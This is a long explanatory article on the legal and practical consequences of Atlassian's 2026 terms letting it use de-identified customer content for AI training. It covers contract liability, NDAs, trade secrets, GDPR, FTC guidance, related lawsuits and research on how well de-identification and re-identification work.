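A leak through a trained model is hard to place in that table. If Atlassian followed section 6.2 and a court accepted its reading, there would be no breach and the supplier would recover nothing. If the court treated the leak as a breach of confidentiality, the supplier could recover at most $20,000. To recover up to $40,000, the supplier would have to show that Atlassian had failed to maintain the security program it promises in section 4.2. That program is supposed to protect data from unauthorized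 "use" as well as disclosure, so the claim is at least arguable.

These limits also cover claims under the addendum. They apply only as far as the law permits, and some courts won't let a company limit its liability for deliberate wrongdoing. Either party can also ask a court to order the other to stop a breach of confidentiality, and a cap on damages doesn't restrict such an order. The order may be more useful than damages to a supplier that discovers the breach early.

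### When changed terms take effect

Under Section 20.9, new terms for a free plan start on the date in Atlassian's notice. For a paid plan, they normally start at the next order or renewal, but Atlassian may bring them in sooner to comply with the law or to reflect new features and updates to how a product works. In every case, Atlassian must make commercially reasonable efforts to post the change 30 days ahead.

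Say the parts supplier renewed for a year on 1 March 2026. Under the normal rule, its old terms would last until the end of February 2027, and Atlassian could not use the supplier's tickets to improve products for others before then. But Atlassian announced 17 August as the date for everyone, and it doesn't specify in its FAQs which part of the clause it relied on. It could argue that the data contribution settings are a new feature. The supplier could answer that a new setting doesn't require a new use of old tickets. The outcome depends on the wording the supplier agreed to in March. According to Atlassian's *Archives*, that version of the Customer Agreement applied from 7 October 2025 to 16 August 2026. Any customer who was partway through an annual subscription last August should compare that version's clause on changes with the current one. Given the limits on damages, this argument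 is probably more useful in a negotiation than in a lawsuit.

A customer that objects to a change mid-subscription can cancel the affected products within 30 days of the notice and get a refund for the remaining time, but it can't insist on keeping the product under the old terms. Atlassian gave customers 90 days to review their settings after it finished rolling them out on 19 May, but the time to cancel with a refund may have been much shorter. Someone who replied to Jason M_ on 21 April wrote that admins had apparently received an email about the change the week before. If that email was the notice, the 30 days ended by about 19 May. A customer that misses the deadline can still cancel at any time under section 12.2, but it gets no refund and must immediately pay any unpaid fees for the term.

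It can be hard to tell which terms are in force. In May, Smith (2026), in *Customer terms on your website date*, asked on Atlassian's forum why the posted terms had an August date and where the current ones were. Another user directed her to the archive. Then ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, detected a further revision on 2 September, mainly to add products billed by usage. Section 4.1, which points to the addendum, is the same in the October agreement as in the one that took effect in August (Atlassian, 2026). Customers should save a dated copy of each document when they sign or renew. They should also check that their billing and technical contacts are up to date, since Atlassian sends formal notices to one of them, and that person may have left.

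### Secrets that belong to someone else

The parts supplier probably got the carmaker's plans under a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements usually let the recipient use the information only for a stated purpose, here making the parts, and share it only with people who need it for that purpose. Keeping notes in Jira normally fits these terms, because the supplier has to keep them somewhere and Atlassian also has a duty of confidentiality. Improving Jira for other companies doesn't help make the parts, so if the supplier leaves in-app data on, the carmaker can argue that the supplier had no right to allow that use of its plans.

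The supplier's best defense is that Atlassian used nothing confidential. If Atlassian's processing reduces the tickets to patterns such as "drawings often need a second approval", the carmaker has lost nothing and would struggle to prove any damage. But this defense depends on how well the processing works, which the supplier can't inspect. It also fails if the non-disclosure agreement forbids every use outside the stated purpose, harmful or not. Turning in-app data off is free, so a supplier that holds a client's plans has little reason to take the risk.

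Metadata causes more trouble because the supplier can't refuse to share it on the cheaper plans. Many non-disclosure agreements cover notes and analyses derived from confidential information, and Atlassian describes part of its metadata as "derivatives of your in-app data" in its FAQs. Under a broadly worded agreement, even a harmless readability score for a page about the carmaker's gearbox could count as derived material. The supplier can ask the carmaker for written consent, keep the carmaker's plans in software that doesn't contribute data, or upgrade to Enterprise and turn metadata off. Consent is likely to be the cheapest option, and the carmaker may well give it if it understands what the scores are.

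The supplier has also promised Atlassian, under section 6.1, that it has made all the disclosures and obtained all the consents Atlassian needs to use the supplier's data as the agreement allows, which now includes the uses in section 6.2. Section 14.3 puts no limit on a customer's liability for breaking this promise. Atlassian would be unlikely to sue a small customer over a ticket. But if the carmaker sued Atlassian, Atlassian could try to recover the cost from the supplier, whose liability wouldn't be capped at $20,000 as Atlassian's is.

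Calder has the same problem with Northgate's password and the office manager's details, as does anyone who accepts confidential information without checking which plan it will end up on.

### Lawyers, doctors and other professions

Some people have a duty of secrecy that doesn't come from a contract. In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent, not just boilerplate in the engagement letter, before putting information about the case into a generative AI tool that learns from what users enter. The risk is that the tool might later reveal one client's information to somebody else. The opinion was written with chatbots in mind, but it makes little difference to the client whether the revealed text came from a chat or a Jira ticket.

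Section 203 of the German criminal code makes it a crime for lawyers, doctors, tax advisers and some others to reveal clients' secrets, but lets them share secrets with service providers as far as this is necessary to use the service. Hosting a law firm's wiki plausibly passes that test. Contributing the firm's text to improve the product for other customers seems much harder to call necessary, since the firm can turn the contribution off and keep the service. Atlassian could answer that properly de-identified text reveals no secret, but relying on Atlassian's filter would be a big risk for a small firm with well-known clients.

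The agreement has a stricter rule for US health records. Under section 6.3, customers must not put health information regulated by HIPAA into Atlassian's cloud products unless they have signed a separate "Business Associate Agreement" with Atlassian. Without that separate agreement, the dental practice on free Confluence shouldn't have patients' information there at all, whether or not it opts out of training, and its liability for putting it there is unlimited.

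### Trade secrets and "reasonable measures"

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. US federal law requires the owner to take "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". A careless company can lose legal protection even if the secret hasn't spread widely.

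Suppose an engineer leaves Calder and takes the plans for offline mode to a competitor, and Calder sues. The competitor's lawyer could point out that Calder had let a vendor use those plans to improve products for other companies, although one free setting would have prevented it. In *Smash Franchise Partners v. Kanda Holdings* (2020), a Delaware court counted unused settings against a company, finding it unlikely to prove that it had protected what it shared on Zoom calls. The company had not required a password or used the waiting room to screen people who joined.

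Calder would have a good reply, because Atlassian has a duty to keep Calder's content confidential. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no such duty. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses had given drawings of its parts to outside manufacturers and often hadn't got them back. A lower court threw out its claim, but the appeals court revived it. The manufacturers had agreed to keep the drawings confidential, and the court reasoned that an owner needn't take precautions that cost more than they are worth.

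None of these cases involved training a model, so they are only a guide. Leaving the default on probably wouldn't destroy a trade secret by itself, because Atlassian's duty of confidentiality remains and almost every company stores secrets with outside vendors. But the competitor could also use the reasoning in *Rockwell*. Turning in-app data off takes a few minutes, and it would be awkward for Calder to explain why it didn't do that to protect a valuable secret. Leaving metadata on is easier to defend on the cheaper plans, because turning it off would require paying for an Enterprise subscription. Calder's position is worst if its own security policy bans the use of company data for AI training and nobody checked the settings. A dated screenshot of the settings page would be useful evidence that somebody checked.

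All this concerns whether Calder took enough care to protect its secret. If a model actually made offline mode public, Calder would have lost the secret no matter what settings it had chosen.

### Clauses to ask for

Atlassian is unlikely to rewrite its addendum for one customer. It explains in the FAQ below the addendum that it has more than 300,000 customers and can't "operationalize individual customer-specific requirements". A very large customer may do better, and so may a customer of a smaller vendor. These are the changes worth asking for:

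- The vendor won't use customer data, or anything derived from it, to train or improve products for others unless the customer agrees in writing. Atlassian's old section 2.1 is a useful precedent to show a vendor, but a new clause should cover all content, including text that never reached an AI feature.
- If the vendor insists on using de-identified data, the definition should exclude anything that someone could link to the customer or its clients, as well as to a person. It should also exclude passwords and unpublished plans.
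- "Aggregated" should come with a number. A phrase might qualify, for example, only if it appears in the content of at least 50 unrelated customers.
- A disclosure through a model's output should count as a breach of confidentiality, with a limit well above one year's fees and the right to claim lost profits.
- The customer's promise to have everyone's consent should cover only what the vendor needs to do to provide the service.
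- A new use of existing content should wait for the customer's agreement, and a change of plan should never turn a refusal into permission.

If a customer can negotiate only one of these, the first is the best choice because it makes most of the others unnecessary. The second is the best fallback because it would close the gap in section 6.2 while still letting the vendor learn general patterns.

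Small customers will usually have to accept the standard contract. Seibert Group's *Atlassians neue Datenpraxis ab 17. August 2026*, a handout from a German Atlassian partner, advises customers who need their data kept in the EU to write to Atlassian with their questions and ask for an answer that cites the relevant clause. Calder could do the same for confidentiality, asking whether a fact about an unreleased product, with no person's name in it, can count as "De-identified and Aggregated Data" under section 6.2. A support agent's reply wouldn't amend the contract, but it could be evidence of how Atlassian interpreted it. A refusal to answer would be a good reason to leave in-app data off.

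## Checking data protection law and rules on changed terms

Tom and Northgate's office manager didn't agree to any contract, but data protection law still gives them rights over what Calder and Atlassian do with information about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. It applies to the manager's work email address and the complaint about Tom's testing, but not to Calder's plans for offline mode, which aren't about a person.

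No regulator or court appears to have ruled on a default like Atlassian's, so a customer has to rely on general rules and rulings on other services. Suppose Calder's office is in Dublin, so the GDPR applies to its tickets.

### Which company is responsible

The GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data for the controller. When Atlassian hosts Calder's tickets, Calder is the controller and Atlassian is the processor. But under Article 28(10), a processor that sets its own purpose for the data becomes a controller for that use. The law firm Dechert explains in *French DPA Sets Conditions for Processors' Reuse of Personal Data* that the vendor then has all of a controller's duties and can be fined for reusing the data improperly.

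Improving Jira for other companies serves Atlassian's purposes more than Calder's, so there is a good case that Atlassian becomes a controller when it does this. *CNIL Opines on Processors' Ability to Reuse Personal Data*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the usual way around this problem. Vendors say that the customer instructed them to anonymize the data, and then they use the result for themselves. Atlassian's addendum is similar, in that Atlassian de-identifies customer data and then uses what remains.

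This argument is more convincing when the customer has a choice. If Calder's admin reads about in-app data contribution and leaves it on, Atlassian can plausibly say that Calder agreed to the processing. Metadata contribution is harder to describe as Calder's instruction, because Calder can't refuse it on the Standard plan. Atlassian could answer that Calder accepted the contract, and that most processors offer standard terms.

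Calder is sometimes a processor too. If an engineer pastes a clinic's staff rota into the ticket to reproduce the bug, Calder is handling the nurses' names for Northgate. Northgate is the controller, Calder is its processor, and Atlassian is a processor working for Calder. Calder then needs Northgate's approval before letting Atlassian use the rota for anything new.

### Removing names also needs a legal basis

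The GDPR treats de-identification as a use of the data, because software has to read and alter a ticket to remove a person's name from it. Vendors often describe it as happening before any use. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose members include the EU's national regulators, confirms that regulators can act against this step. A company must also document it, even if the only aim is to make the data anonymous.

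The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, but replacing a person's name with a code usually doesn't make data anonymous. The GDPR calls this "pseudonymization", and the result is still personal data for anyone who can reasonably connect the code with the person. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the same pseudonymized data can be personal for one holder but not for another who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

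That ruling helps a company that receives coded data from someone else, but it helps Atlassian much less because Atlassian also stores the original tickets. If Atlassian could match a stripped copy to Calder's ticket by comparing the wording, the copy is probably still personal data for Atlassian. A count of how often thousands of customers searched for "vacation policy" would be much easier to defend as anonymous.

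### Whether the new purpose fits the old one

A company that collected personal data for one purpose can't freely use it for another. Under Article 6(4), unless the people concerned consent or a law permits the new use, the controller has to consider:

- how closely the two purposes are connected
- the context in which it collected the data
- how sensitive the data is
- what the new use could do to the people concerned
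- what safeguards it has.

The EDPB left this test out of its opinion on AI models but told national regulators to consider it. The most useful guidance comes from France's regulator, the CNIL. According to Cooley's *France issues processor guidelines on reusing personal data*, the CNIL published conditions in January 2022 for processors that want to reuse customers' data, including to improve their products.

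In an example close to Atlassian's case, the CNIL wrote that a cloud provider's reuse of data to improve its services "could be considered compatible" with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Reuse for marketing would probably not be compatible. Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, gives anonymization as an example of a safeguard and adds that the customer is free to refuse even when the purposes are compatible.

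The CNIL accepts that a vendor may have a good enough purpose, but its procedure fits badly with an opt-out default. The customer has to run the test for each specific use and approve that use in writing, and can't give a general approval in advance. An admin who never opened the settings page has neither run the test nor approved anything. Atlassian could point to the addendum as the written approval, but permission to improve its products "generally" looks like the blanket approval that the CNIL ruled out. Requiring customers to contribute metadata is also hard to reconcile with their freedom to refuse, at least where the metadata still relates to a person.

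Herzog, an Israeli law firm, reports the CNIL's view that a customer can't use the compatibility test for data it first collected with people's consent and will probably need fresh consent. If Northgate's manager had ticked a box to let Calder record a support call, Calder couldn't treat that as permission to contribute the transcript.

The CNIL's guidance doesn't bind the Irish regulator. It dates from early 2022, before ChatGPT, when improving a cloud service seldom meant training a model that might repeat a customer's text. A regulator could reasonably be stricter about such training today.

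### Whether legitimate interest is enough

A controller also needs one of the legal bases listed in the GDPR. Atlassian could hardly get consent from everyone named in a ticket, so the most likely basis for a vendor in its position is "legitimate interest". This basis lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a lawful and specific interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

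Atlassian should have little trouble showing that it has a legitimate interest, since the EDPB accepts developing a chatbot that helps users as one. Showing that it needs personal data is harder, because the use isn't necessary if a model would learn just as well without that data. A search model doesn't need data that identifies Tom to learn that people looking for "rota export" often open a certain kind of page. A language model may need realistic sentences, but they seldom have to contain real names. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, a measure it considers particularly suitable for training language models.

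The final comparison depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that a statement in a privacy policy doesn't by itself make people expect their data to train a model. It also asks whether those people have any direct relationship with the company. Tom has an Atlassian account, but Northgate's manager wrote to Calder for help and may never have heard of Jira.

The Court of Justice expressed a related doubt in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), about Facebook's collection of data on what users did elsewhere online. It accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could outweigh users' rights, because the collection was so extensive and users couldn't reasonably expect it. Atlassian can distinguish its case because it says it removes identities and aggregates the data, whereas Meta was building profiles of individuals.

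The Higher Regional Court of Cologne was more favorable to AI training in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training its models on adult users' public posts. After a preliminary review, it accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis, partly because the posts were public and users could object. Jira tickets are visible only to people with access, so a vendor that trains on them can't argue that they are public.

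The right to object causes Atlassian a practical problem too. The EDPB counts an opt-out as a safeguard in a company's favor when it is unconditional and offered before training starts to the people described in the data. Atlassian gives the choice to Calder's admin instead. Tom can still object under Article 21 if Atlassian relies on legitimate interest, but he would have to know about the training and write to Atlassian. If de-identification has worked well, Atlassian may no longer be able to find the text about him.

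Legitimate interest isn't enough for health information and other categories that the GDPR specially protects. A ticket that reads "Reassign to Priya, Tom is having back surgery" contains health information. The EDPB repeats a Court of Justice ruling that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the stricter rules apply to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Atlassian would therefore need a filter that reliably finds such remarks in ordinary sentences, or another legal ground for using them.

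Under these rules, a vendor has a reasonable case for training on well-filtered metadata. Its case for training on the text of tickets by default is much weaker, because the text contains more information about people who don't expect this use and can't easily refuse it.

### Who has to tell Tom and the office manager

Herzog reports that, in the CNIL's view, the original controller must tell people about the new purpose for their data and whether they can object. The controller can delegate this to a processor that already has their contact details. Dechert recommends that the contract specify who informs people and that the controller update its privacy policy.

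For Calder, that means adding a paragraph to its staff privacy notice and another to its client notice. Both are easy to add. It is harder to inform people whose names appear in a ticket only because someone else mentioned them. The GDPR makes an exception where informing people would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB allows this exception only when a company fully meets the conditions. Calder shouldn't assume that Atlassian will tell anyone, since Calder promised in the contract that it had made all the necessary disclosures itself.

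Before contributing text, a customer in the EU could reasonably ask its vendor for three documents: an explanation of who the data controller is for the training, the vendor's legitimate-interest assessment, and the notice the vendor gives to people without accounts. A vendor that has done the legal work should have all three.

### When a trained model is anonymous, and when it isn't

The GDPR can still apply to a model after training ends, because weights can retain information from the training data that somebody could extract. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case. Some vendors argue that the GDPR no longer applies because a model contains only numbers, but the EDPB rejected this as a general rule.

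A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, using any means that someone would reasonably be likely to use, is "insignificant" for every person in the training data. This covers both deliberate extraction from the weights and accidental disclosure in an answer. The EDPB expects evidence, such as records of how the company filtered the data and the results of attacks on the finished model. Passing a test against one known attack is evidence only about that attack. A model open to the public generally needs to be more resistant to attacks than a model that only a company's own staff can reach. A model shared by Atlassian's customers would fall between the two.

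If a company trained its model unlawfully, the consequences depend on what the model retains:

- If it still contains personal data and the same company runs it, the regulator decides whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. A company that relies on legitimate interest will find that the earlier breach counts against it.
- If another organization uses the model as a controller, that organization should have made an appropriate check of how the developer obtained the data. The check should be more thorough when the risk to people is greater.
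- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect later use. The regulator can still act against the training itself.

The possible penalties include fines and, in serious cases, an order to delete the model. Even if Calder contributes no training data, if it uses an assistant whose model retains other people's data, it may have to show that it asked the vendor where the training data came from. That duty is clearest where a regulator or court has already found the training unlawful, because Calder couldn't claim it didn't know.

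### What the EU may change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU technology law. One change would narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. Another, Article 88c, would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, at first resisted both. It opposed the new AI article in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In the position announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council kept the existing definition of personal data but accepted a version of the AI article, now called Article 88 bis.

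*Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, sets out the details. A company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, who could object whatever legal basis the company used. Sensitive data could remain in training data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. These rules would give Atlassian a clearer way to deal with the remark about Tom's surgery. They would help less with de-identification, because under a new Article 25a a processor would always be subject to the GDPR, even if it couldn't identify anyone in pseudonymized data.

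The privacy group noyb is much more pessimistic in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026). It argues that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail and that people's old chats would be included. Noyb correctly says that the right to object adds little protection, since it already applies to legitimate interest. But "automatically" seems too strong if the article still refers to the ordinary legitimate-interest rule, which includes weighing the interests involved.

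The Omnibus is still a draft, so a vendor cannot yet rely on it as a legal basis. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

### What US regulators have said about changed terms

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), it warned that a company might break the law if it started using people's data for AI training and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024) concluded that updating a privacy policy may not be enough on its own to notify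 people of a major change.

The FTC had already acted on this principle in a case against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading program. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) describes the case, from two decades earlier, in which the FTC accused the company of changing its privacy policy, without notice or consent, so that it could share customers' data with other companies.

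The agency has also warned AI companies about promises of confidentiality. Fox Rothschild's *AI, the FTC and consumer facing applications* (2024) lists the promise not to use customers' data for undisclosed purposes, such as training, among its key points. The agency's warning also covers workarounds, so a vendor that promised not to train on chats and then trained on summaries of them could be in trouble.

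Atlassian gave customers months of notice, so the change wasn't surreptitious. It is more open to criticism as retroactive if Atlassian uses tickets that customers wrote under its old promise. The opt-out partly answers that criticism for in-app data, but not for metadata whose use a customer can't refuse. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in other cases, so its protection could extend to a firm like Calder.

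The FTC's website index still listed the warning about changed terms in May 2026, and the law on unfair and deceptive practices remains in force. But the warning is a blog post, which doesn't bind the agency, and the FTC's approach to AI has since softened. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of earlier FTC actions that might burden AI development. That December, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. The Rytr case didn't concern changed terms, so the FTC's decision didn't withdraw the warning, but a customer shouldn't count on the agency to enforce it.

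### Lawsuits over professional content

Some customers have gone to court themselves. In January 2025, a LinkedIn Premium subscriber sued the company in California, alleging that it had disclosed customers' private messages to others for AI training. The suspicion was understandable, because LinkedIn had recently added a data-sharing setting and changed its privacy policy. The company denied the claim. The subscriber dropped the suit nine days after filing it, before any court had ruled, and his lawyers said LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it hadn't disclosed private messages for AI training.

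Otter.ai makes software that joins online meetings and transcribes them. In August 2025, Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, sued the company in California after it recorded a call he was on. He alleges that Otter recorded him without his consent and used such recordings to train its speech recognition. Otter says in its privacy policy that it de-identifies recordings before training, and it relies on account holders to get permission from other participants. Like Northgate's manager, Brewer had his words end up in a vendor's data because someone else decided to use its product.

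The suit against Figma, which makes design software, is the closest to Atlassian's case. Figma's training policy took effect in August 2024, with the use of customers' content for training on by default for its two cheaper plans and off by default for its two more expensive ones. The complaint, filed in California in November 2025, alleges that Figma enrolled customers without proper permission and used their designs to build AI tools. Figma denies training on customers' data without authorization and says that it de-identifies the data and looks for general patterns. To decide the dispute, a court would have to consider whether customers authorize training by leaving a default setting unchanged. The complaints against Otter and Figma are allegations, not findings, and any later rulings would appear on the court's docket for each case.

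## Judging whether de-identified content still reveals an organization

Otter, Figma and Atlassian all say they de-identify content before training on it. De-identification mainly protects people, and many company secrets don't mention anyone. In *Data Contribution for AI*, a post on Atlassian's forum, Kazanjian (2026) asked what would protect his company's intellectual property, and another user pointed him to a general page about Atlassian's AI.

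### What happens to one ticket

Suppose someone at Calder adds this comment to the ticket about the failed export:

> Helen Marsh at Northgate (helen@northgate.example) called again. The export runs out of memory for any clinic with more than 400 staff. Don't fix it, because offline mode replaces it in March. Northgate pays €9 a user and will leave if we charge more than €10.

In Atlassian's step-by-step example of how it handles such text, its software sorts a new work item into metadata ("Story points: 3") and in-app data ("Fix login error on iOS after the latest mobile update"). It then removes names and email addresses and looks for patterns across customers. The sentence about iOS contains no names or email addresses, so this removal would leave it unchanged.

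De-identification would remove "Helen Marsh" and her email address from Calder's comment. A competitor could still read why the export fails, when offline mode arrives and how much Northgate will pay. The name "Northgate" might also remain, because Atlassian's promise covers only individuals.

Atlassian also describes two kinds of processing that keep much less of the text:

| Processing | What remains of the comment |
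|---|---|
| Remove names and email addresses | Everything except Helen Marsh's details |
| Compute attributes | A label such as "bug", an effort estimate, a readability score |
| Keep only phrases that many customers use | "Out of memory", perhaps "offline mode" |

The attributes and common phrases mostly omit the cause of the failure, the product plan and the price. Many companies have an "offline mode", so the phrase reveals little without Calder's name and the month.

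The risk therefore depends on which version a model trains on. Atlassian doesn't promise to apply its filter for rare phrases to every use of in-app data, so Calder can't rule out that a model trains on the full sentences.

### How well software finds names

Software can find personal details by matching patterns, which works for text with a fixed format, such as an email address. Named-entity models learn from labeled examples to recognize the names of people, places and organizations in context. A large language model can follow a written instruction to find or replace personal details. Many tools combine these methods. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, uses patterns for details such as account numbers and a named-entity model for names.

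Researchers usually measure a detector's recall, which is the share of details it finds. For *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) generated sentences with typos, missing punctuation and mixed languages. The detector Presidio found every US social security number and 95% of people's names, but only 46% of locations, compared with about 73% of locations in clean text. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, found 78% of names. These figures slightly overstate recall because the test counted partly marked details as found.

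On real text, a detector's results depend heavily on what its developers trained it to find. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports recall on hospital notes:

| Detail | Model built for such notes | OpenAI's general detector |
|---|---|---|
| Caregivers' names | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Dates | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Healthcare organizations | 94.7% | 12.6% |
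| Professions | 72.7% | 0% |

The specialized model did as well as two human annotators, who found about 99% of the caregivers' names. OpenAI's detector probably missed most of the organizations because its developers designed it for personal data. A tool like that could work as intended on Calder's comment and still leave "Northgate" in the text.

Commercial tools have similar gaps. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four detectors on 1,773 hand-labeled documents. Presidio found 97% of the documents containing a social security number, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. The researchers were looking for eleven sensitive types, including seven that none of the tools could detect, which is why they labeled the documents by hand.

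Prices may be even harder to detect. In *PIIBench* (2026), financial entities were the most common type in the test data, but only a system built for financial reporting tags identified any of them correctly.

Large language models can recognize a wider range of details, but they still miss some. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. The exact figures deserve some caution because the sensitivity ratings were the weakest part of the benchmark.

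Small error rates also add up. If a detector finds 95% of names and its misses are independent, a ticket that names ten people has a 40% chance of keeping at least one name. A detector that flags more text can remove so much harmless text that the rest is less useful for training. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), Presidio found 91% of the personal details in clinical notes, but about 39% of what it flagged wasn't personal.

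Several models fine-tuned for clinical notes found 99% of the personal details, and 99% of what they flagged was personal. A vendor could probably get closer to those rates by training a detector on tickets, and it might not need customers' tickets. A version of the MedDeID model trained on synthetic notes still found 95.3% of caregivers' names.

### Recognizing people from what remains

Removing every name from a text still leaves clues about who wrote it or appears in it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles there. A language model summarized each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a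 cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users were probably easier to identify than most people because they weren't hiding who they were.

The same researchers also tried the agent on Anthropic's published, partly redacted interviews with scientists. It appeared to identify 9 of 33, based on their manual check of the matches. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) had earlier identified 6 of 24.

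Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how much different changes to the text would help. They had a language model write 822 interviews based on real people's public information, so they knew the right answers. They then chose 143 interviews whose subject at least one AI model had identified, changed the text and tried again with 12 model configurations:

| Change to the text | Average share identified |
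|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names and other entities with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Mask with Presidio, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Redact passages that a specially trained model marked as revealing | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

After Presidio masked the interviews, at least one configuration still identified the subject in 85% of them. The clues were often ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period.

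These rates are much higher than a vendor should expect for ordinary text. The subjects all had public profiles, and Wen and Li chose interviews that a model could already identify. Across all 1,250 interviews Anthropic had published, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. A customer can't infer from either figure how often an attacker would succeed with Jira tickets, which are shorter but may contain more specific facts.

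De-identification works much better when someone specifies what to remove. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated medical conversations, meeting transcripts and chatbot sessions about invented people with realistic combinations of details. They ran the text through a range of de-identification tools and had GPT-4.1 guess what the tools had removed. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details that fewer than five people in the US would match.

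On average, the tools left 44% of people identifiable when the text gave their details in standard form, and 69% when it gave them in unusual ways. One method rewrites the text repeatedly, using a language model's guesses to find what still needs changing. When the researchers gave it the exact list of details to remove, it left only 2% of people identifiable in the standard-form text, compared with 56% when it used Presidio's general list. A vendor could probably protect business secrets better by listing prices, launch dates and unreleased features as details to remove.

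None of these experiments tried to identify a company, but the method would be much the same. Companies publish press releases, job ads and release notes, and an AI agent could compare these with a comment about clinic rotas. Calder's announcement of offline mode in March might connect the old comment to Calder. By then the plan would be public, but the price Northgate pays would still be secret.

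### Why a common phrase can still be secret

A vendor can avoid much of this risk by keeping short phrases instead of whole sentences and dropping phrases that few customers use. In a simple version, the vendor sets a minimum number, k, and keeps a phrase only if at least k customers use it.

Suppose k is 50. Calder's codename for offline mode is Project Heron, and nobody outside the company knows it. A carmaker calls its unreleased model Project Larkspur. It has shared that name under non-disclosure agreements with 60 suppliers, all of which write about it in Jira. The rule would treat these invented examples as follows:

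| Phrase | Customers who use it | Confidential? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation policy | 20,000 | No | Keep |
| Northgate rota | 1 | No | Drop |
| Project Heron | 1 | Yes | Drop |
| Project Larkspur | 60 | Yes | Keep |

The rule protects Heron but not Larkspur, because the number of companies that use a phrase doesn't show whether they are free to share it. Raising k to 100 would drop Larkspur, but a codename shared with 150 suppliers would still pass. A vendor could count companies that work on the same project as one customer, but it would have to know which companies work together.

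It also matters whether the vendor counts customers or users. If the minimum is 50 users, a codename used at a company with 3,000 employees can meet it even if no other company knows the codename.

Atlassian's public documents on data contribution don't give a threshold for its own filter, so a customer can't work out whether a name known to 10, 60 or 500 companies would pass. Once a phrase passes, Atlassian may keep it for up to seven years.

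In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must anonymize search data, a different kind of data from workspace content, before sharing it with rival search engines. Google must remove any query containing a name or other specific term that 50 or fewer signed-in users searched for over the previous 13 months. It must also remove very long queries and can link at most three related queries from one person. Contracts forbid the recipients to re-identify anyone.

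d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, tried to find 98,501 named people in a sample of this data, using public information about events they had attended. Google checked the suspected matches. The researchers correctly identified 0.094% of their targets, or about one in a thousand, and each verified match took an average of three hours. The rate is far lower than in the interview experiments, probably in part because short fragments give an attacker fewer clues to combine.

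That is encouraging for a vendor that keeps only common fragments, but the researchers didn't attack names that Google's detectors might have missed. The Commission's rules are also meant to protect the people who search, not the people they search for. If more than 50 users search for a private person's name, it can stay in the data, much like Larkspur.

Strict filtering also removes much of what makes the data useful. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the Commission found that Google's original method removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. A software vendor that wants to learn from unusual work would have a similar reason to set a low minimum.

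### Summaries of many conversations

A vendor can also have language models summarize private text and keep only summaries that cover many people. Anthropic's Clio system does this to study how people use Claude. A model first summarizes each chat. The prompt in *Clio* (2024) instructs it to leave out personal details and all proper nouns, which should remove "Northgate" as well as "Helen Marsh". Software then groups similar summaries and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. Another model describes each remaining group, and a final check looks for private information.

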